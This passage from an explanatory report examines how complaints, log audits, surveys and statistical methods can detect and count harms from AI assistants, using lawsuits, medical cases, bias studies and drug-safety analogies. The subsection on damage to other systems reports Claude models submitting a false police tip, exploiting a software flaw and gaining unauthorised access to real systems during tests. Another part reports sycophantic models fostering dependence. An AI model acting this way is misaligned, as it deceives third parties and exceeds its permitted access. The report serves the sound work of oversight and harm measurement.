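The sample has the same kinds of gaps as other logs. It covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The court had earlier worried about deletions, and a proposed order on sampling filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) quotes the court's hypothetical example of users who get around a paywall with ChatGPT and then delete the conversation to avoid liability. If many users did this, the remaining logs would understate how often people use ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

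OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which the company says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions. The interval covers only sampling error. The count also depends on what the expert accepted as verbatim and whether the search found every case. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

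In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs. Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. He had not ruled by mid-November, when Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reported that he had accepted 56 outside briefs.

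If a developer that audits its logs for harm keeps the sampled conversations, others can recheck its results, but someone who sues the company may be able to obtain them. Deleting the conversations promptly protects users, but outsiders then cannot check the published rate.

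## Which harms each method misses

Even auditors who read every conversation would miss some harms, because some leave no sign in the text and others affect people who took no part in the conversation. Finding a harm, estimating how often it happens and showing that the assistant caused it are separate tasks, and a method that does one well can fail at the others.

### Bad advice that nobody questions

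*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an American hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He had used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, after asking ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw his chat log, so they don't know what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older ChatGPT model what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide.

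Bromide poisoning is so rare today that doctors who find a case will look for an explanation. But if a chatbot suggests the wrong dose of a common medicine and a patient's blood pressure rises, that patient looks like anyone else with high blood pressure. Harm from bad financial advice can be even harder to notice. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to keep savings in an account with poor returns for ten years never sees how much more money they would otherwise have had.

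If the reviewers know the subject, a log audit would usually be the first method to find bad advice that users think is good, and it could estimate how often the assistant gives it. These users won't complain. A survey could count the people who acted on the advice, but not those it misled.

Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether the advice leaves people worse off. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group that used its normal sources. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Someone who tested only the models would have expected a large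 benefit. The models date from 2024, and people may do better with current ones.

### Delusion and dependence that users value

Users often approve of conversations that distort their beliefs, so the first report of a reinforced delusion may come from a relative, like the mother in Utah who wrote to the FTC. If no relative is close enough to notice, a log audit is the most likely way to find the delusion. An audit can also estimate how often an assistant endorses delusions. Dependence is easier to count with a survey, because people can say how often they see friends or how they would feel without the chatbot, even if they don't see a problem in what they report.

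An experiment can distinguish a chatbot that makes people dependent from one that attracts people who are already lonely, which neither an audit nor a survey can do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss one of their own quarrels with either a flattering or a less flattering model. The flattered group became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, prior loneliness or stubbornness can't explain the difference. But these were ordinary quarrels, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that endorses psychotic delusions.

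### Suicide and violence

Someone who has died can't complain or answer a survey, so relatives or the authorities have to report the harm, and they need a reason to look at the chats. Police may search an attacker's phone after a killing, but perhaps nobody will search the phone of someone who died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations when they went through his phone. They sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility.

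On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders.

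Claims in lawsuits are allegations, and even if they are all true, they can't show how common such harms are, because lawyers choose their strongest examples. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the logs and internal documents related to a single death, which no survey can do.

Death records count suicides fairly completely, but they don't list the chatbots a person used. Even matching death records to chatbot use would not establish cause. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have told it about their despair, and their transcripts would be alarming to read. A 2% change in the rate would amount to about 1,440 deaths a year. If ChatGPT caused an increase of that size, nothing would distinguish the extra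 deaths from the other 72,000. If it caused a decrease, many of the alarming transcripts would still exist.

An assistant caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the assistant, so they have to compare groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance. Simply comparing users with non-users can mislead, because people who confide in a chatbot may have been worse off to begin with.

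An experiment on whether chatbots increase suicide would be impractical even if it were ethical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rise, researchers would need about 440 million people in each group for a year. To detect a doubling, they would need about 260,000 in each. More realistically, they could compare people who have attempted suicide with similar people who have not, looking at how both groups used chatbots beforehand. This could reveal a strong association, though it might arise because despair led people to use chatbots.

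### Victims who never used the assistant

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X and can edit photos. Around the start of 2026, many users had it turn photos of real people into sexual images. A survey of Grok's users would have missed the victims who had never used it. But the images are a large part of the harm, and anyone with a sample of Grok's output can count them.

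The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok produced over 11 days. About 65% were sexualized, including 101 images of children, according to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group used these results to estimate that about 3 million of all 4.6 million images from the period were sexualized, including 23,000 of children. Sampling error alone gives the estimate for children a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

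Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) later found a much lower share in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, which covers about 2 million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026. Grok had generated an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those conversations produced a sexual image of a real person without consent. The Center's 65% is for sexualized images in general, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. X had also restricted the feature on 14 January. The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, so the 3% could be too low. If all of those conversations were abusive, the share would be nearly 6%.

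Complaints probably brought the problem to light first, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, and some may never learn that the images exist. Those who do may find that reporting achieves little. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which reports to X of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

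Grok posted the images from its own account, so there is no doubt that it made them. When someone drafts a fraudulent letter in a private chat, the victim and the developer each have only part of the evidence. The victim may report the fraud to the police or in a crime survey without knowing that a chatbot wrote the letter. The developer has the draft but usually can't tell whether anybody sent it.

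### Damage on someone else's system

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. It falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

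Complaints, surveys and an ordinary log audit would all have missed this false tip. It was in the police's records, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, but the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, so they could not have complained about it or described it to an interviewer. A random sample of customers' conversations would not have included it, because it happened in one of Anthropic's own tests. Even a reviewer with the transcript might have let it pass, because Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

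Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers other cases, such as Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. More serious intrusions can also go unnoticed. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

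A developer's record of everything its agents do, including in internal tests, is the best place to find and count the damage they cause. Showing that an agent caused the damage is easier than showing that an assistant caused a suicide, and it needs no comparison group. For example, Anthropic and the police both have a record of the form that Claude sent to the police.

### Answers that look fair one at a time

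A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request gets a plausible figure. She has no way of knowing that a man with the same qualifications would have got a higher one.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports the results of 80,000 queries to four language models. The job and qualifications stayed the same, and only the candidate's first name and pronouns changed. On average, the models recommended that men ask for $5,820 more than women. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In a separate set of 6,000 open-ended queries, 80% of the recommendations to negotiate for childcare support went to women.

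A reviewer who read only one of these answers would have no reason to flag it. Comparing men's and women's real conversations would not settle whether the assistant treats them differently, because the two groups may have different jobs and ask in different ways. Changing only the name removes those differences, so the test can be small. The salary gaps were between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations. A researcher could usually detect the largest gap with about 50 queries for each sex, and the smallest with about 800.

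Estimating how often unequal treatment happens requires questions people really ask. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's models answer each one under different user names. It used only opening messages because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Across random English messages, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was above 2% when the oldest model was asked to write a story.

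Name tests miss bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about. A name that signals race also signals social class, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, so the test can't show which of the two a model responds to. Results also depend on which answer the researchers measure. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that models estimated higher salaries for men, while an earlier study of interview decisions had found a bias in favour of women.

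Because these are experiments, they show that the name changed the answer, but not that the answer changed anybody's pay. To show that, researchers would have to give job seekers different advice at random and record how much pay they asked for and how much they got.

### Misuse too rare to sample

A random sample of any practical size can only put an upper limit on how often very rare events happen. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test. If ten of those 481 million transcripts contained an incident, a random sample of 1.5 million would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them. Anthropic needed a targeted search, which works only for problems that somebody has thought to look for.

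Victims of rare misuse may notice the harm without being able to trace it to an AI assistant. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims could report the extortion, but a ransom demand doesn't reveal which software the criminal used, so only Anthropic could connect the crime to Claude. That connection doesn't show whether the criminal would have succeeded without Claude. Researchers could study this by giving volunteers a simulated target and letting only half of them use an assistant.

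### Slow and widespread effects

Some harms build up over years. Suppose that following the chatbot's salary advice lowers a woman's starting pay by $582 a year, a tenth of the average gap that Born and colleagues found. If her pay then rises by 3% a year, she loses about $27,700 over 30 years, and no single conversation shows a loss of that size.

Other effects appear only across a whole group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave randomly chosen writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI ideas. An auditor who judged each story separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

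Repeating the same survey questions for years is the most likely way to notice and measure slow changes in people's lives, but many other things change over the same period, so it's hard to tell which changes assistants caused. Even an experiment comparing people with and without assistants may give the wrong answer, because assistants can affect people who don't use them. If applicants with chatbots send employers ten times as many applications, applicants without chatbots also wait longer for a reply, so comparing the two groups would understate the harm. Researchers would have to compare whole schools, towns or job markets that adopted assistants at different times.

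### Sampling common harms and waiting for reports of rare ones

| Harm | Voluntary reports | Log audit | Population survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice that the user never discovers | Miss it, because the user sees nothing wrong | Finds it if reviewers know the subject | Counts people who acted on advice, but they don't know it was bad |
| Delusion or dependence that the user values | Come mainly from relatives, because the user is content | Counts endorsed delusions, but sees little of life offline | Measures dependence, but deluded people may not recognise their delusion |
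| Suicide or violence | Depend on relatives or police finding the chats | Finds warning signs, but rarely learns of the death | Can't reach the dead, though it could ask relatives |
| Fraud, harassment or fake sexual images of non-users | Come from victims who discover the harm, often unaware of AI's part in it | Counts images, but can't tell whether a fraudster sent a letter | Reaches non-users, but they may not know that AI was involved |
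| Damage by an agent on someone else's system | Miss it if the owner hasn't noticed | Finds it if the logs cover every action and internal tests | Misses it if the owner hasn't noticed |
| Unequal treatment | Miss it, because users don't see each other's answers | Finds it only if auditors rerun requests with another name | Misses it, because respondents can't compare answers |
| Very rare misuse | May reveal a case, if the victim can trace it | Probably draws no cases at random, so needs a targeted search | Probably includes no victims |
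| Slow or society-wide effects | Miss them, because there is no single event to report | Misses them, because each conversation looks normal | Detects change if repeated for years, but not its cause |

Sampling for common harms and relying on complaints for rare, severe ones often works. A random audit is a good way to count everyday medical errors, but if bad cleaning instructions burn one user in a million, a complaint will probably arrive long before a random sample includes the conversation.

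But the gap in salary advice between men and women could affect most women who ask certain models for a figure, and auditors could read a million randomly chosen conversations one at a time without noticing it. They could miss lost friendships just as easily. If someone gives up evenings with friends to chat with an assistant about films, the transcripts contain only talk about films.

Waiting for reports of severe harm misses cases where nobody connects the harm to an assistant. If the spam filter had let Claude's tip through, detectives might have questioned an innocent person. Neither the detectives nor the suspect would have had any reason to complain to Anthropic.

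## Combining reports, audits and surveys in one estimate

Complaints, log audits and surveys miss different harms, but adding their totals doesn't give a complete count. The same harm could be counted three times if it appears in a complaint, an audited log and a survey response, and harms that no source recorded would still be missing. Better methods use a random sample to estimate how much the complaints leave out, or use the complaints to decide what the sample should measure.

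### Matching complaints to a random sample

Suppose auditors read a random 1% of a developer's conversations from one year and find 300 harmful ones, which implies about 30,000 in total. They then check the complaint records and find that three of the 300 led to a complaint, so the estimated reporting rate is 1%. With only three matches, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Each complaint could therefore represent between 35 and nearly 500 harmful conversations.

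Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch and mark *n*₁ fish, release them, later catch *n*₂ fish, and find that *m* of those have marks. If marked fish are as easy to catch as the others, the marked share of the second catch (*m* / *n*₂) should roughly equal the marked share of the whole lake (*n*₁ / *N*). Solving for the total gives the capture-recapture formula:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

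Here the conversations that drew complaints are the marked fish, and the random sample is the second catch. If the developer received 300 valid complaints in the year, *N* is 300 × 300 / 3, or 30,000 again.

The auditors know they read 1% of the conversations, so they can estimate the total without the capture-recapture formula by multiplying the 300 cases they found by 100. This gives 30,000, with an interval of about 26,700 to 33,600. The capture-recapture estimate has a much wider interval, about 10,000 to 145,000, because it depends on only three matches. If the auditors have checked all 300 complaints, they can also estimate the reporting rate more precisely by dividing 300 by 30,000, which narrows the interval to between 0.9% and 1.1%. Matching is more useful when they can't check every complaint, perhaps because a regulator holds the letters and will confirm only whether particular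 users wrote one.

If there are no matches, the formula divides by zero. The Chapman estimator avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives about 22,600 in the example. The estimate tends to be too low when there are few matches. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a population of 1,000 with 50 cases, and the estimator averaged 46 when the random sample covered a tenth of the people.

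Auditors can also fail to match a complaint to the conversation it is about. If they miss half the true matches, the estimated reporting rate halves and the capture-recapture total doubles. Reliable matching requires the identifiers that privacy protections are meant to remove.

### Why the second list has to be random

The fish formula works only if being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other. A random sample meets this condition by design, even if the complaints are unrepresentative. But reviewers can still break it if they know which conversations drew complaints, because they may look harder for faults in them. The developer should therefore hide this information from reviewers. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) stresses that researchers must obtain the sample's findings independently of the first list.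 *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that the sampling can't affect who comes forward. An AI developer could likewise wait a few weeks for late complaints before drawing the sample.

Two lists of complaints usually fail the condition, because the people who write to one organisation are likelier to write to another. Imagine that 30,000 people have come to harm and 3,000 of them are persistent complainers, each with a 10% chance of writing to the developer and a separate 10% chance of writing to the FTC. For the other 27,000, each chance is 0.1%. Each list will contain about 327 people, and about 30 will be on both. The formula then gives

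327 × 327 / 30 ≈ 3,600

which is less than an eighth of the true total. The estimate mostly counts persistent complainers, since the other 27,000 people contribute almost nothing to the overlap.

The opposite error can also occur if the developer resolves complaints so well that those users don't also complain to the FTC. The overlap between the two lists will then be too small and the estimated total too high. Someone with only the two lists can't tell which error is larger.

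### When the sample can't contain the harm

Matching can't account for harms that leave no sign in the transcript. In the first example, the 30,000 are all visible harms, and the 1% reporting rate applies only to them.

Suppose there are also 20,000 invisible harms, such as burns from bad cleaning advice that reviewers didn't recognise as dangerous. If the victims complain at the same 1% rate, they send another 200 complaints, and dividing all 500 complaints by 1% gives 50,000, the correct total. If only 0.1% of these victims complain, the same calculation gives 32,000, and if 5% do, it gives 130,000. A burn is a strong reason to complain, but only for people who connect it to the chatbot, so we can't guess whether the rate is higher or lower than for visible harms.

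A population survey can supply the missing reporting rate. The US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) calculates its 48% reporting rate for violent crime from victims' answers, without matching them to police records.

Researchers can also use a survey to measure how much an audit misses. They could ask respondents who describe a harm to share the conversation, then mix those conversations with others and give them to the audit's reviewers without saying which are which. If the reviewers find a problem in 20 of 50 conversations shared by these respondents, the audit is catching about 40% of the harms that people report in surveys. This figure would be rough, since people who share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and some respondents may be wrong about what harmed them.

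### Reading every reported conversation and a sample of the rest

Auditors who can check all the complaints have a simpler option. They read every conversation that drew a complaint and count the *A* harmful ones. They then read a random fraction *f* of the remaining conversations and find *B* harmful ones. The estimated total is

*N* = *A* + *B* / *f*

Suppose 500 of a million conversations draw a complaint or a thumbs-down, and reviewers confirm harm in 200 of them. The reviewers also read a random 1% of the other 999,500 and find eight harmful conversations. The estimated total is 200 + 8 / 0.01, or 1,000 harmful conversations, with a 95% interval of about 550 to 1,780. All the uncertainty comes from the sample, because the reviewers checked every reported conversation.

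Doerfler and colleagues tested this method on 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported some of the patients whose cancer had returned, and the researchers confirmed 64 of these reports. They also had medical records reviewed for a random sample of 200 patients, which showed 31 recurrences, including 19 that hospitals had not reported. Those 19 were about 10% of the 188 sampled patients without a confirmed report. Applying that share to all 965 patients without one gives an estimated 97.5 unreported recurrences, and adding the 64 confirmed cases gives a total of 161.5.

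| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 117.8–210.4 |
| Capture-recapture (Chapman) | 159.0 | 119.7–263.0 |
| Reported cases plus a sample of the rest | 161.5 | 130.1–203.5 |

The three estimates are almost the same, but the two-part method has the narrowest interval. The hospital reports alone would have missed about 60% of the recurrences.

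The reported cases are less certain than the method assumes. The 200 sampled patients included 15 whose reported recurrences had passed the checks, and the second review rejected three of those recurrences. The researchers dropped those three but had no second review for the other 52 reported cases. If a fifth of those were also wrong, the total would be about ten too high. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts Based on Error-Prone Diagnostic* (2022) adapts the method to reports that may be mistaken. Auditors of AI conversations would also have to correct for their own classification errors.

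Reports help more when they contain a larger share of the cases. The hospitals had reported about 40% of the recurrences, and including those reports made the interval about a fifth narrower. If users report only 1% of harmful conversations, reading those reports reduces the margin of error by about half a percent. The method therefore works best for severe harms that people often report. Reviewers may still want to read complaints that add little to the estimate, to help the people who sent them.

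Combining reports with a random sample also solves the problem of overlapping lists. Doerfler and colleagues note that researchers can merge several lists into one and count a case as reported if any list contains it. An AI developer could combine thumbs-downs, emails and letters forwarded by regulators, remove the duplicates, and read everything that remains. It wouldn't matter that the same people tend to use all three channels, because the random sample covers everyone else.

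### Letting complaints suggest what to count

Drug regulators combine reports and records differently, using doctors' and patients' incomplete reports of suspected side effects to decide what to investigate. A common test compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for other drugs. The same test would work for assistants. If 40 of 1,000 complaints about one assistant and 100 of 10,000 complaints about its competitors concern wrong medicine doses, the shares are 4% and 1%, a ratio of four.

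Gaining users or adding a report button doesn't change this ratio if every type of complaint increases by the same proportion. But a news story about wrong doses would probably raise it even if the assistant hadn't changed. The ratio is a reason to investigate, but a poor measure of how many people received a wrong dose.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can investigate such signals with Sentinel, a network of health insurers and medical systems that Congress called for in 2007. The members keep their patients' records, run the FDA's queries on them and send back mostly summary results. Because the records include people who took a drug and had no trouble, the FDA can calculate a rate, which it can't do from side-effect reports.

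The approach worked for RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Manufacturers had withdrawn an earlier rotavirus vaccine in 1999 because it sometimes caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. A trial of RotaTeq in about 70,000 infants found no increase in intussusception, but after the vaccine's release, reports of the condition clustered three to six days after the first dose. Yih and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014) used Sentinel's pilot system to compare infants' risk in the three weeks after vaccination with their risk in the following three weeks, adjusting for age. Among about 508,000 first doses, they found roughly 1.5 extra cases per 100,000, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.2.

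About half the infants in the original trial received the vaccine, so at that rate we would expect only half an extra case in the trial. The reports suggested a risk that the trial was too small to detect, and the records confirmed that it was real but very small. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label, and doctors still recommend vaccination because rotavirus puts far more infants in hospital than the vaccine does.

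Reports were misleading about dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The agency soon received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding, which made dabigatran look more dangerous than warfarin. Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA described the agency's check in the same journal in 2013. In the pilot system's records, new users of dabigatran had 1.6 hospital stays for stomach or bowel bleeding per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for new users of warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more often with dabigatran because they had known about warfarin's bleeding risk for decades.

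That comparison did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients later found that dabigatran carried a lower risk of bleeding inside the skull but a higher risk of major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. The reports therefore reflected a real danger for older patients, but they were a poor way to judge which drug was safer overall.

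AI developers could use a random sample of logs as their equivalent of Sentinel's records. Suppose people complain in April that an assistant is telling users to stop antidepressants suddenly. Auditors use the complaints to define this advice, then look for it in 200,000 random conversations from before the assistant's March update and 200,000 from after. If they find 12 cases before and 40 after, the advice has become roughly three times as common, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If they find about 25 in each sample, the complaints probably increased for some other reason, such as publicity.

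Testing many types of complaint for changes requires caution because, with the usual 5% threshold, checking 100 types would produce about five apparent changes even if nothing had changed. A second random sample would show which changes were real.

### What a statistical model can add

A statistical model can combine sources that are each too weak by themselves. The NCVS interviews too few people in most states to give reliable state crime rates, so the Bureau of Justice Statistics has published survey estimates for only the 22 largest states. *Bayesian Estimation of State-Level Crime Victimization Rates* (Berg, 2025) uses a model to estimate rates for all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The bureau published the report but does not treat it as official statistics.

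The model predicts each state's rate from police data and from the pattern across all states, then combines the prediction with the state's own survey result. In a simplified version with one type of crime, the survey result gets the weight

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *S*)

where *V* is how much true rates vary around the prediction from state to state, and *S* is the sampling variance of that state's survey result. A state with many interviews has a small *S*, so its own result counts for nearly everything. If *S* is four times *V*, the survey gets a weight of only 0.2. Should the survey show 40 crimes per 1,000 people in such a state and the prediction be 20, the model's answer is about 23. (It averages logarithms, which gives 40^0.2 × 20^0.8.) Berg's full model handles several types of crime and two periods, 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, at once.

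The model improved the survey's least reliable estimates most and hardly changed those that were already reliable. For most states and crimes, its standard error was between 10% and 30% of the estimate, usually smaller than the survey's. For a state with 20 violent crimes per 1,000 people, a standard error of 20% means a margin of error of about 8 either way. That is too wide to rank similar states, but narrow enough to separate Oregon (49.3 in 2020–2022) from Alabama (8.7).

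Berg calls the police data "weak covariates" because they often predicted the survey results poorly. In the model, police data had no statistically significant relationship with simple assault in either period. They had one with violent crime as a whole in 2017–2019 but not in 2020–2022. They did help to predict theft in both periods. Much of the improvement in the violent crime estimates therefore probably came from pooling information across states, crimes and years.

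The model also worked poorly with estimates at or near zero. In 2020–2022 the survey recorded almost no serious violence in North Dakota, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Berg estimated that category by subtracting simple assault from all violent crime, but that estimate was still very unstable. North Dakota also went from the highest rate of simple assault in the country, 52.7 per 1,000, to an overall violent crime rate below the national 18.8. Berg advises caution about that change and suggests averaging six years of data instead of three.

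An AI developer could use such a model to estimate harm in each language or country, with audit results in place of the crime survey and complaints per user in place of police data. If complaints predicted harm poorly, the model would give them little weight. But the audit would find no harmful conversations in most small groups, so the developer would need a model designed for counts, which can handle zeros.

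The method assumes that an extreme result from a small sample is mostly chance and moves it towards the prediction, as it did when it turned 40 into 23. This is dangerous in safety work, because if an assistant really does give terrible medical advice in Tagalog, the model could make the problem look ordinary. When a language has an extreme result, auditors should read more conversations in it before they accept the model's lower figure. The model also can't correct an error that affects every group, such as a classifier's failure to detect a certain kind of harm.

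### When the sources disagree

Two sources may seem to conflict only because they count different things. The US homicide rate based on death certificates includes negligent killings and also deaths from terrorist attacks, which made it jump in 2001. The FBI counts only murder and non-negligent manslaughter, as Lohr explains. The gap between the two rates in 2001 doesn't mean either was wrong.

When an audit and a survey seem to disagree, investigators should convert both figures to the same definition, period and population before looking for errors. Suppose an audit finds 20,000 conversations a week in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines, while a survey finds that 30,000 people followed such advice in the past three months. Over 13 weeks, the audit's figure becomes 260,000 conversations, nearly nine times the survey's figure. But if each affected user had four such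 conversations, 65,000 people received the advice, and if half of them followed it, the estimate from the audit is 32,500 people, close to the survey's 30,000.

Someone who chose the four and the half after seeing the gap could make almost any two totals match. The developer should measure them separately, by linking conversations to accounts and by asking users what they did, and choose the methods before comparing the totals.

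If a gap remains, investigators can compare the number of complaints, which both sources should agree on. They could ask survey respondents whether they complained to the developer, scale up the answers and compare the result with the developer's records. If the survey implies 50,000 complaints and the developer has 5,000, then the developer is losing complaints or people are wrongly remembering that they complained. Investigators can look into either problem without settling how much harm there is.

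### Changing a measure without losing the trend

Definitions and classifiers have to change as assistants do, but a change in either can look like a rise or fall in harm. To avoid this problem in the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), the Bureau of Justice Statistics randomly split the 2024 sample between the old and new questionnaires. *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (Truman and Brotsos, 2023) sets out the three comparisons this would allow. The old questionnaire shows the change from 2023 to 2024, the new one shows the change from 2024 to 2025, and comparing the two halves of the 2024 sample shows the effect of the questionnaire.

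If the bureau had simply switched questionnaires, violent crime would have appeared to rise by 28% in a year, from 22.5 to 28.7 per 1,000 people. The old questionnaire showed a rise of less than 4%, which could have been due to chance.

Rates from Tapp and Coen and from Truman and Tapp show that the effect varied greatly by crime:

| Crime in 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference |
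|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | −4% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | +31% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | +17% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% |

The first four rates are per 1,000 people and the others per 1,000 households. Asher observes that the differences were generally larger for crimes that often go unreported, although vehicle theft is an exception. Some of the variation is sampling error, but adding 23%, the overall difference for violent crime, to every old rate would still be a poor way to convert the old series to the new one. It would raise robbery from 2.2 to 2.7, although the new questionnaire found no increase in robbery.

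The property crime totals need another correction. They are 97.6 under the old questionnaire and 138.0 under the new one, but the new total includes 10.4 for vandalism. Without vandalism, the new total is 127.6, so the increase is 31% instead of 41%.

Running both questionnaires left each with half the usual sample, which made margins of error about 1.4 times as wide. The bureau had considered interviewing more households, but this would have required more new interviewers, who tend to record more crime. In figures Langton (2018) presented for the bureau, new interviewers recorded 35.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people in first interviews in 2016 and experienced ones recorded 18.8, though some of the difference may come from where they worked. The bureau also worried that training on the new questionnaire would change how interviewers used the old one.

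The alternatives to an overlap are worse. When the bureau changed its sample in 2006, it had to treat that year as a break in the series and could show changes only for urban and suburban areas. In 2011, after refresher training affected the results, it excluded the cases handled by the first interviewers to be retrained.

AI developers can do better than the bureau because they can run two classifiers on the same conversations. If the old classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations and the new one flags 150, the measured rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15% with no change in the assistant. If both classifiers flag 80 of the same conversations, reviewers need to read only the 90 on which they disagree to find out why the rate rose. Suppose the reviewers confirm harm in 40 of the 70 that only the new classifier flagged and in 5 of the 20 that only the old one flagged. The new classifier then finds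 35 more real cases and raises 15 more false alarms. The comparison should continue through at least one update to the assistant, since a new writing style may affect the two classifiers differently.

This requires keeping a working copy of the old classifier, including its exact instructions. A developer that relies on another company's model may lose the old version when that company retires it.

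Developers should also keep a core set of harms whose definitions don't change, and publish new categories separately until they have earlier figures to compare against. When the Crime Survey for England and Wales added fraud and computer misuse, anyone who compared the new total with the previous year's would have thought crime had nearly doubled.

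## Who should run the count, and what the law now requires

At present the developer usually chooses which harms to count, how to look for them and whether to publish the result, and it has incentives not to look thoroughly.

### Why a careful developer looks worse

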